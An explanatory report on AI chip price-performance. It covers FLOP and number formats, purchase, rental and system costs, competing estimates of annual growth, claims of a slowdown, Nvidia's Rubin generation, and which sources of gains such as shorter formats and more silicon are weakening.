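# Hardware price-performance and the limits on large-scale computing

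## What compute is, how it is priced, and why forecasters track it

Compute is the amount of calculation that a computer, or a building full of computers, can carry out. Training an AI model and simulating the climate both take a great deal of it. AI companies mostly buy or rent their compute, while many scientists apply to public programmes that grant time on supercomputers. How much either group can get depends partly on how quickly chip performance per dollar improves, and partly on the steps between making a chip and running a program on it.

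### FLOP, precision and one example chip

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The number of FLOPs measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. The two are easy to confuse because datasheets write FLOP/s as "FLOPS". One teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second.

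An AI chip is a processor that companies build or sell mainly for AI work. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as hardware for drawing images and turned out to suit AI because they do thousands of multiplications at once. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, catalogues more than 180 models. The H100, a GPU from the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used of them in 2023 and 2024, and it makes a convenient example. Nvidia gives it several speeds, in trillions of FLOP/s:

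| Number format | Ordinary (dense) arithmetic | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | – |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | – |
| FP32 | 67 | – |
| FP16, tensor cores | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, so "the speed of an H100" means little unless the row and column are specified.

The rows differ mainly in precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. FP64 uses 64 bits and suits simulations where small rounding errors would accumulate. AI models can use much less precise numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain that 16-bit arithmetic runs faster than 32-bit, needs less area on the chip and takes up half the memory. The jump from 67 to 989 in the table is far larger than halving the bits would give, and most of it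 comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one operation. Each first-generation tensor core, in 2017, did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, and each step counts as two FLOP.

Sparsity is a shortcut that doubles a chip's nominal speed by skipping zeros, but it works only when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Nvidia's specification table prints the doubled figures for the low-precision formats and marks them with an asterisk. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, lists FP16 speeds with and without sparsity. The speed without sparsity, called dense speed, is safer for comparisons because many programs lack this pattern of zeros.

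Even the dense figure of 989 trillion FLOP/s is an upper limit. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, or about 1.7 trillion FP16 numbers at two bytes each. To reach the limit, a program would have to perform nearly 600 operations for each number it reads. If it performs fewer, the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time.

Supercomputers group their chips into servers called nodes, and a node-hour is one hour's use of one node. Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight H100 chips, so a node-hour on it is eight chip-hours, or at most about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP in dense FP16. A node with older or fewer chips would do much less computation in an hour, so the node-hour is a poor unit for comparing supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At full speed, that would take about 18 million DGX H100 node-hours,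 or about two months on 100,000 H100s.

Analysts often convert different chips to H100-equivalents so they can add them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. The conversion uses datasheet speeds, but two chips with the same rated speed can perform quite differently on a real program.

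### Three prices

One price of a chip is its purchase price. Nvidia publishes no single list price for the H100, but Epoch AI puts its market price at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its purchase price gives its price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar, which most long-run charts use. For example, the chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds and inflation-adjusted purchase prices, and excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

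Purchase prices are not always comparable across chips. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay manufacturing partners to supply them, so Epoch AI uses that procurement cost as the price. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivered nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in late 2025. Part of the gap reflects Nvidia's high profit margin, and an outside customer probably would not have been able to buy a TPU at the price Google paid.

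The rental price is what a customer pays per hour to use one chip that someone else owns. Most users of AI computing pay this price.

The full cost of a running system includes the chips, the servers around them, the network, the building, the power supply and the electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. According to Epoch AI, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need power. Epoch AI estimates that a large Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has capital costs of $35 billion for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, almost double the price of an H100 alone. The comparison is only a rough guide to the costs beyond the chips, because the site runs on Amazon's own chips rather than H100s.

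A simplified calculation shows how the rental price needed to recover a chip's purchase cost depends on its lifespan and use. Suppose a chip and its share of the system cost $50,000 and last four years. If customers rent the chip every hour, the owner needs to charge about $1.43 an hour to recover that cost. If it is idle half the time, the owner needs $2.85. If newer chips end demand for it after three years, the owner needs $1.90 even with no idle time. Electricity adds only about 11 cents an hour, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The calculation leaves out interest and staff costs.

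The prices can diverge, though, because owners cannot simply charge what they need. Rent depends on how many chip-hours people want this month and how many working chips are available. If demand jumps, rents on old chips can rise even while the newest chips offer more FLOP/s per purchase dollar than ever, because new chips take months to make and install. When a large batch of new chips comes online, rents on the old ones can fall although nobody's purchase cost has changed. The system cost follows the price of land, transformers and grid connections, so it can move independently of the other two.

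Computing performance has become much cheaper even though chips have become much more expensive. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300, a chip of the later Blackwell generation, costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost in 2016. It delivers roughly 200 times the performance by Epoch AI's measure, which adjusts for precision.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Writers on hardware describe the same trend sometimes as a percentage per year and sometimes as a doubling time. Converting between them takes one step. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year stands at (1 + g)^t times its starting value after t years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives

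doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For growth of 20% a year, ln 1.20 is 0.182, and 0.693 / 0.182 is 3.8 years.

| Growth per year | ln(1 + g) | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.182 | 3.8 years | 6-fold |
| 40% | 0.336 | 2.1 years | 29-fold |
| 49% | 0.399 | 1.7 years | 54-fold |

The last column shows why people argue over differences that look small. Raising annual growth from 40% to 49% shortens the doubling time by only about four months, but nearly doubles the result after ten years. Dividing 70 by the percentage, a common shortcut for finding the doubling time, is too inaccurate at these growth rates. For 49% it gives 1.4 years instead of 1.7. Conversely, a doubling time of T years means annual growth of 2^(1/T) − 1, so doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year.

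### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law goes back to *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), a magazine article by Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper until too many chips come out faulty, so at any time some number gives the lowest cost per component. Moore observed that this number, about 50 in 1965, had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore based the projection on a line through five data points, and in 1975 he revised the expected pace to a doubling every two years. The law describes components and their cost rather than speed, although people often use it as a yardstick for speed. Epoch AI did so in a 2022 study of GPU prices, while acknowledging that the comparison was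 loose.

Dennard scaling explains why smaller components also made computers faster without making them hotter. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor κ, typically about 1.4 per generation. The same area then holds κ² as many transistors, each switches κ times as fast, and each switch takes 1/κ³ of the energy. These factors multiply to 1, so the power per unit of area stays constant while the chip does κ³, or nearly three times, as much work. This ended in the early 2000s because transistors leak a little current even when they are off. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volt cut from the threshold voltage, the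 level at which the transistor turns on. Leakage was negligible while thresholds were near 0.8 volts, but by the 90-nanometre generation it had become a noticeable part of a chip's power use. Designers therefore stopped lowering the threshold, and they could not keep lowering the supply voltage without slowing the transistors down. In 2005, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues' *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* already described supply voltages as scaling "slowly, if at all" from the 130-nanometre generation onward. When the voltage stays fixed, a new generation does only about 1.4 times the work of the old one at the same power.

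Transistors kept shrinking after that, but designers had to find other ways to use them to gain speed. They put many modest processors on a chip instead of one very fast one, and they built circuits for particular tasks, an approach the National Research Council had singled out as promising. Tensor cores are a later example of such circuits. These gains have had drawbacks that the earlier ones mostly lacked. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that faster GPUs have generally also used more power and cost more.

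### Why AI forecasters follow these numbers

Models trained with more compute have so far tended to perform better, so forecasts of AI progress usually include a forecast of compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated when training transformative AI might become affordable, assuming that price-performance would double about every 2.5 years.

Better chips account for only part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If both rates held for three years, training compute would grow 125-fold and chip performance per dollar 3.3-fold. Spending would have to grow nearly 40-fold to make up the difference, which is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's finding that training costs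 are rising 3.5-fold a year.

An older breakdown by Epoch AI splits the growth differently but also suggests that spending accounts for the larger part. In its sample of leading models, mostly from 2018 on, the speed of each chip rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contribute a little over a quarter of the total. The rest comes from more chips and longer runs, which both cost money. The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models in the sample are missing at least one of these figures.

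Compute spending cannot keep multiplying for long. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would raise the quarterly figure to nearly $160 billion. Once budgets level off, compute can grow only about as fast as price-performance, unless developers run their chips longer or use them more fully. Better algorithms can still get more out of each FLOP, so slower growth in compute would not by itself mean that AI stops improving.

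### From a chip design to a running job

Price-performance determines how much computation a dollar could buy in principle. Turning that into a finished calculation takes several steps, and compute can run short at any of them.

Computing capacity starts with the design of the chip, which fixes its peak speed. Datasheets and prices provide a record of this stage. Manufacturing the chip then requires silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor) and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory on one base. The finished chips need a building with enough power. Chip companies disclose little production and sales data consistently, so researchers work out volumes from earnings reports and analysts' estimates. In most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales, the top is about twice the bottom.

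By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Many other users rent compute, and the evidence on the rental market consists of hourly prices and reports of customers whom suppliers turned away. Users of public supercomputers apply for machine time instead. A committee awards a project an allocation, which is an amount of machine time for a fixed period, and the programme's files show how much applicants requested and how much they received.

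An allocation is permission to run jobs, but each job still has to wait in a queue. The software that manages the queue records when a user submitted a job and when the job started. Once the job is running, other logs record failures and how heavily the job uses the chips.

Relieving a shortage at one step may only reveal another at the next. A company can receive chips before it has the power to run them, and a scientist allotted ample computing time can still wait days for a large job to start. The records for each step also measure different things, so a figure for one step is a poor guide to another. Sales data include chips that have been shipped but not yet installed. A queue log lists a node as busy once a job reserves it, even if half its chips are idle.

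## How much more computation a dollar buys each year

The main estimates of price-performance growth since 2022 range from 26% a year, which means doubling every three years, to 49% a year, which means doubling every 1.7 years. Much of that spread comes from analysts' choices before fitting a trend: which number format to measure, which price to divide by, and how heavily to weight chips that few people bought.

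### Datasheet speeds and launch prices

Epoch AI's 2022 study combined two older datasets of 223 and 413 GPUs. The analysts removed duplicates and dropped models released before 2006, because they could not trace the source of those models' speed figures. That left 470 models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each model's FP32 speed by its price and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the result. The slope gave a doubling time of 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or growth of about 33% a year.

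Subsets of the data produced different estimates. Price-performance doubled every 2.07 years among 26 GPU models that researchers had used to train well-known AI systems, and every 2.95 years among the 57 models that led on price-performance in a given month. The 26-model estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI also suspected that AI laboratories had moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew, which would steepen the measured trend without any change in the hardware. It settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years as the best description of the period.

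Del Sozzo and colleagues narrowed the question to one product line, the 102 datacenter GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Their model is

Y = α e^(βt)

where Y is the quantity of interest, such as FP16 speed per dollar, and t is the year. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope β, so annual growth is e^β − 1. FP16 speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year and FP32 speed per dollar 31.3%, both for dense arithmetic. Counting the sparsity shortcut raises these rates to 49.7% and 39.6%.

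The dataset is weakest on prices. Nvidia usually doesn't announce retail prices for its best datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate their own prices, so the dataset has launch prices for only 68 of its 102 models. Those prices rose 14.8% a year on average, and 22.7% a year for the fastest chip of each year. As a result, speed per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly among the fastest chips than across the whole line.

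Memory per dollar has improved far more slowly than computing speed per dollar. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew 4.6% a year on cards with conventional graphics memory and 7.8% a year on all cards, while memory capacity per dollar grew 9% to 11% a year. At the measured rates, ten years of growth would multiply FP16 speed per dollar by 31 and bandwidth per dollar by 1.6 to 2.1. For a program that spends most of its time waiting for data, performance per dollar would improve little more than bandwidth per dollar.

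### Weighting chips by sales

In a regression over models, an obscure card counts as much as the H100 and its close relative the H200, on which buyers spent about $125 billion from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 series instead measures what the average dollar bought. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × nᵢ) / Σ (pᵢ × nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of chips of type i sold in the quarter and pᵢ is the price of one. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 does 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second, and multiplying by 8 gives about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. In FP16 it does 989 trillion, and multiplying by 16 gives the same total. The multiplication therefore cancels the gain from shorter numbers whenever halving the bits exactly doubles the speed.

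The formula is equivalent to averaging each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by its share of spending. In the last quarter of 2025, the GB300 accounted for 53% of the spending that Epoch AI tracks and had 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Its predecessor, the GB200, accounted for 26% and had 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. Google's TPU v6e had 5.88 times but accounted for less than 3% of spending, so it had little effect on the average, which was 2.3 times the H100's.

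Average price-performance rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025. A fitted exponential gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The series covers 24 chips. Every chip except the H100 has a single price throughout, so the series doesn't reflect later discounts on the others.

| Source | Chips and period | What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
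|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 speed | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in AI research | FP32 speed | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 leading GPUs | FP32 speed | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16 speed | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same | FP32 speed | 31% | 2.5 years |
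| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same | Memory bandwidth | 5–8% | 9–15 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per second | 49% | 1.7 years |

### Why the estimates differ

The number format makes the largest difference, as a comparison of two Nvidia chips shows. By Epoch AI's bit-adjusted measure, the GB300 of 2025 has 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 at 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Price-performance therefore doubled about every 1.7 years between the two chips.

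But the 200-fold figure depends on the GB300's 4-bit speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, the GPU inside GB300 systems, at 14,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and 4,500 trillion in FP8. Halving the bits more than triples the speed, so the bit adjustment no longer fully cancels the speedup. In FP16 the B300 reaches 2,250 trillion, about 118 times the P100's 19 trillion. Dividing by the same factor of 5.5 gives a 21-fold gain per dollar. That is a doubling every two years, or 41% a year, almost exactly the FP16 rate for Nvidia's whole datacenter line.

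The sales-weighted series is just as sensitive. Recalculating its quarterly averages with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers the fitted growth from 49% to about 40% a year. The higher figure applies only to buyers whose programs can run in 4-bit arithmetic.

Analysts also disagree about how to treat tensor cores. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, from 2023, tracks them separately from a chip's ordinary circuits. Speed jumped roughly tenfold when Nvidia added tensor cores, but keeping two series means that the jump doesn't raise the growth rate in either. Del Sozzo and colleagues use one series because both kinds of circuit compete for the same area of silicon. This is one reason they find that FP16 performance per dollar grows 41% a year, compared with the 30% they take from Epoch AI's work. The other is that Epoch AI covers about 170 devices, many of them rarely used for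 AI, from several makers. A single series better describes what buyers gained, but its trend includes a jump that Nvidia can make only once.

Inflation matters less. Epoch AI's sales-weighted growth is 49% in constant dollars and 45% before adjusting for inflation, because an unchanged price falls in real terms as other prices rise. Del Sozzo and colleagues use unadjusted launch prices. US consumer prices rose roughly 2.5% a year over their period, so adjusting for inflation would raise their 41% to about 44%. Our World in Data also adjusts by consumer prices, because it lacks an index specific to AI hardware, and explains that the result measures what else the money could have bought.

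The type of price matters too. Launch prices don't reflect later discounts and shortages, and reported transaction prices vary with the customer and order size. Epoch AI uses procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's chips, but this has only a small effect on the average because these chips make up a small share of spending. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the average for the end of 2025 from 2.33 to 2.18 times an H100.

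Some economists report how fast the price of computing speed falls rather than how fast speed per dollar rises, which gives a smaller percentage for the same change. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Baily and co-authors found that the price of a given computing speed falls by about 24% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 32% more speed each year (1/0.76 ≈ 1.32). This is close to the 31% for FP32 on Nvidia's datacenter chips, although Baily and co-authors included gaming and laptop GPUs and left out tensor cores.

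### Huang's law

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted a much faster trend, known as "Huang's law". Its original form holds that GPU performance improves 25-fold every five years, or 90% a year. Epoch AI found this a poor fit for FP32 performance from 2006 to 2021 and called it "strongly overstated". At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia presented a steeper version, a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from the P100's 19 trillion FP16 operations per second to 20,000 trillion for the B200, a Blackwell chip. This implies growth of 138% a year.

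Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the comparison uses five chips and mixes number formats. The B200 figure is for FP4 with sparsity. Removing sparsity halves it, and going from 4 bits to 16 divides it by about four, so the like-for-like gain is about 130-fold. Huang's law also leaves out price. The launch price of Nvidia's fastest chips rose 22.7% a year over the longer period, or fivefold in eight years at that rate. Dividing the 130-fold gain by five gives about 26-fold per dollar, or 50% a year.

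The remaining growth is still fast, in line with the other estimates for AI chips. Shorter number formats can add little more, though, because a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

### Whether growth has slowed

Claims of a slowdown began well before the current AI boom. Epoch AI's 2022 survey of earlier work cites a 2001 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the instructions per second a dollar buys doubled every 1.6 years. The research group AI Impacts reported in 2019 that FP32 speed per dollar on GPUs was doubling only every 4.4 years. Ajeya Cotra put the doubling time at three to four years for the decade to 2018. Compared directly, these estimates suggest that progress had slowed by more than half.

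Later data did not support that conclusion for GPUs. Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 2.46 years from 470 GPU models, and the upper end of its interval, 2.72 years, is far below 4.4 years. AI Impacts had found a doubling time of 1.8 years for one kind of FP16 arithmetic, but Epoch AI considered its nine data points too few. Nordhaus's figure is also for central processors running ordinary instructions, so it differs from a GPU trend in both the hardware and the unit of measurement.

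Progress in central processors did slow. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who has measured chip prices and performance for decades, found that the performance of Intel's desktop processors grew about 70% a year in the late 1990s. Del Sozzo and colleagues, a team that includes Flamm, describe processor progress as slowing since then, while the FP16 speed of Nvidia's fastest GPUs has grown at nearly that earlier rate. Computing speed per dollar kept growing even after the density of transistors available at the lowest price stopped rising, which Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* dates to more than a decade ago.

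A more recent slowdown appears in Epoch AI's sales-weighted series, which grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The quarterly data make it possible to compare growth over any pair of dates:

| From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | Q3 2024 | 8% |
| Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | 119% |
| Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | 10% |
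| Q4 2023 | Q4 2025 | 61% |
| Q1 2023 | Q4 2025 | 40% |

An analyst in the autumn of 2024 could have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, and a year later that it had never been faster. Even over the full period, the two end points give 40%, while the fitted line gives 49% because it also uses the ten quarters in between.

The flat stretch came mostly from the timing of a product generation. H100s and H200s accounted for 70% of spending in the second quarter of 2024, and their price had barely moved. US export controls also contributed. Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for sale to China under those controls, and it offered less than a third of an H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, the 8% in the first row would be about 14%.

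A statistical test for a break compares one trend line for the whole period with separate lines before and after a chosen date. Call the sum of squared errors around the single line S₁, the sum around the two separate lines S₂, and the number of data points n. The test statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

and a large value means that the second line improves the fit by more than chance would. For the logarithms of Epoch AI's 12 quarterly averages, with a break after the second quarter of 2024, S₁ is 0.235 and S₂ is 0.0285. F is then about 29, and anything above 4.5 passes the usual 5% threshold.

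So the series does contain a break, but it is an acceleration, and the test overstates how certain it is. The test assumes that the analyst chose the date in advance, but the date came from looking at the data. It also treats the quarters as independent, although the same few chips dominate successive quarters. The evidence for the break is in effect a single event, the switch from the H100's generation to Blackwell.

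A convincing test for a lasting slowdown would need to use one number format and one definition of price throughout. It would need a stricter threshold for statistical significance if the analyst searches the data for the date the slowdown began. It would also need several chip generations before and after that date. Nvidia has started a new datacenter generation about every two years since 2018, so three generations on each side would take around 12 years.

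A moderate slowdown could go undetected even in the 18 years of data that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected. For FP16 speed per dollar, the slope β is 0.342, and the closeness of the fit implies a standard error of about 0.014. Fitting a separate line to each half of the period would multiply that error by √8 if the chips are evenly spread, because each line would have half the points over half the span. Taking the difference between the two slopes multiplies it by another √2. The slopes would then have to differ by about 0.11, twice the resulting error, to be distinguishable from noise. That is roughly the difference between 49% and 33% annual growth.

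Forecasts of slower progress are hard to check for the same reason. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years, or 36% a year. Epoch AI's series rose 2.5-fold in its first 33 months. The forecast would still allow another 40-fold rise over the following 12 years, or 35% a year, so the recent growth is only weak evidence against it.

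The number format can also determine whether growth in performance per dollar appears to have sped up or slowed down. From the P100 in 2016 to the H100 in early 2023, performance per constant dollar grew about 13-fold, or 44% a year. From the H100 to the GB300 in mid-2025, it grew another 2.9-fold, or 60% a year, on Epoch AI's measure, but only about 1.8-fold, or 31% a year, in FP16.

### The Rubin generation

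Rubin, Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell, extends the same split. It has already brought in over a sixth of the company's revenue in a single quarter, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The best available price is Morgan Stanley's estimate of $55,000 per GPU for the largest cloud companies, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports a 57% rise in GPU costs from the Blackwell system, which implies about $35,000 for a B300.

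Combining these prices with Nvidia's specifications for Rubin and Del Sozzo and colleagues' data for the B300 gives the following comparison, with all speeds dense:

| | B300 | Rubin | Change per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, trillion operations/s | 14,000 | 35,000 | +59% |
| FP8, trillion operations/s | 4,500 | 17,500 | +148% |
| FP16, trillion operations/s | 2,250 | 4,000 | +13% |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 7.7 | 19.2 | +59% |
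| Memory capacity, GB | 270 | 288 | −32% |

A dollar buys far more 8-bit arithmetic than it did a generation earlier, but only slightly more 16-bit arithmetic. Bandwidth per dollar jumped after growing only 5% to 8% a year for nearly two decades, but capacity per dollar fell sharply. For scientists who need FP64, a dollar buys roughly a quarter as much speed as it did in 2023, because Rubin performs 33 trillion FP64 operations per second, about half as many as an H100, and costs nearly twice as much.

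An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, modelled 1,948 GPUs by transistor size and number of cores. It predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in single precision (FP32). Rubin's general-purpose circuits reach 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, near the bottom of that range. Its specialised tensor cores reach 2 × 10^15, above the ceiling the model set for general-purpose circuits, but in TF32, a format that stores numbers less precisely than FP32.

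The comparison is less favourable for complete systems. Rubin comes in racks that combine 72 GPUs with processors, memory, networking and cooling. Morgan Stanley estimates that cloud companies will pay about $7.8 million for one, against about $4 million for a GB300 rack. PC Gamer notes that these are estimates of customer prices, and that Nvidia's own costs are probably much lower. At these prices, the Rubin rack delivers about 28% more FP4 speed per dollar and about 9% less at FP16, partly because memory has become so expensive.

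Other price estimates give very different results. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports a higher figure for Rubin from another investment firm. For the older GB300 rack, Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* cites reported prices of $6 million to $6.5 million, well above Morgan Stanley's $4 million. Depending on which estimates are right, FP16 speed per dollar could have fallen by as much as 22% or risen by as much as 48%. An error that large at the end of a short series could make progress appear to slow when it hasn't, or hide a real slowdown.

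Measured performance can improve more than the datasheets suggest. Based on peak speeds and purchase prices, Rubin offers about 2.4 times the performance per dollar of a GB200. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found a fivefold gain when they compared early Rubin samples with current GB200 systems, both running DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Nvidia advertises a tenfold fall in the cost of generating text with another model. Both figures are for running a finished model, where memory bandwidth often limits speed, so they do not apply to every kind of computing.

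Rubin will enter the sales-weighted average as buyers switch to it. At $55,000, it offers about 4.2 times the bit-adjusted performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. If buyers put half of all spending into Rubin and the other half into the same mix as at the end of 2025, the average would rise by about 40%. However, the price may not hold. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the 2028 financial year.

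## Where the gains come from and which are weakening

Most of the recent growth in AI chip speed comes from shorter number formats, circuits built for matrix arithmetic, and more silicon in each chip. Smaller transistors, which drove progress for decades, have added comparatively little. Designers can repeat some of these steps only a few more times, so how long growth can continue depends partly on which steps produced it.

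### From the H100 to the B300

A chip's peak speed is the product of its silicon area, the number of transistors per unit of area, and the operations per second that each transistor contributes. The table below splits the increase from Nvidia's H100 to its B300 into these three factors. Nvidia publishes the transistor counts and speeds, and *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives the silicon areas. All speeds are for dense operations.

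| | H100 | B300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area, mm² | 814 | about 1,600 | 2.0 |
| Transistors per mm², millions | 98 | 130 | 1.3 |
| FP8 operations per second per transistor | 24,700 | 24,000 | 0.97 |
| Speed in the shortest format, relative to FP8 | 1 (FP8) | 3 (FP4) | 3.0 |
| Peak speed, trillion operations/s | 1,979 | 15,000 | 7.6 |

In FP8 the B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, and it has 2.6 times as many transistors. The extra transistors therefore account for the whole FP8 gain. The remaining factor of three comes from switching to 4-bit numbers. (These speeds are for the fastest version of the B300. The version in Nvidia's eight-chip servers is up to 10% slower.)

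The B300 also costs more. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it has 3.54 times the bit-adjusted performance of the H200 but only 2.57 times the performance per dollar, so its price must be about 1.38 times the H200's. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. At that price, a dollar spent on the B300 buys about 5.5 times as many operations as one spent on the H200 if a program can move from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, and 1.8 times as many if it stays with 8 bits.

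The other gains depend on power, which the table does not include. Doubling the circuitry at the same switching rate roughly doubles the power needed, and maximum power rose from 700 watts to 1,400. FP8 operations per joule improved by only about 26%.

Nearly all of the FP8 gain from the H100 to the B300 came from adding multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that hold a GPU's arithmetic circuits, and doubling the work each does per clock cycle. The H100 has 132 multiprocessors that each do 4,096 FP8 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, while the B300 has 160 that each do 8,192. A faster clock added only about 4%. Until the late 2010s, clock speed had mattered most. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), which covers more than 4,000 processors, ranks rising frequency as the main source of GPU gains, with larger dies and higher power also contributing.

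### Twelve years of gains

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published two versions of a longer breakdown. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) reports the first, which explains a 1,000-fold gain in ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends it to a 5,000-fold gain between the K20X of 2012 and the B200 of 2024. The last column below gives each factor's share of the 5,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

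| Source of the gain | 2023 version | 2024 version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | |

Nearly all of the difference between the two versions comes from halving the number format's bit width once more and adding a second die. Smaller transistors contributed a factor of 1.2, and the instructions contributed nothing.

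Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that past growth rates will continue, because many of the gains came from steps that may soon yield less. Dally is more optimistic and expects roughly another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected most future gains to come from chip design, since they saw no real successor to the transistor.

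### Smaller transistors and more silicon

Transistors are still shrinking. Nvidia moved to a 3-nanometre process for Rubin and counts 336 billion transistors on its two full-size dies, 62% more than on Blackwell's. Rubin's FP16 speed is 78% higher than that of the server version of the B300, so most of the gain came from the extra transistors.

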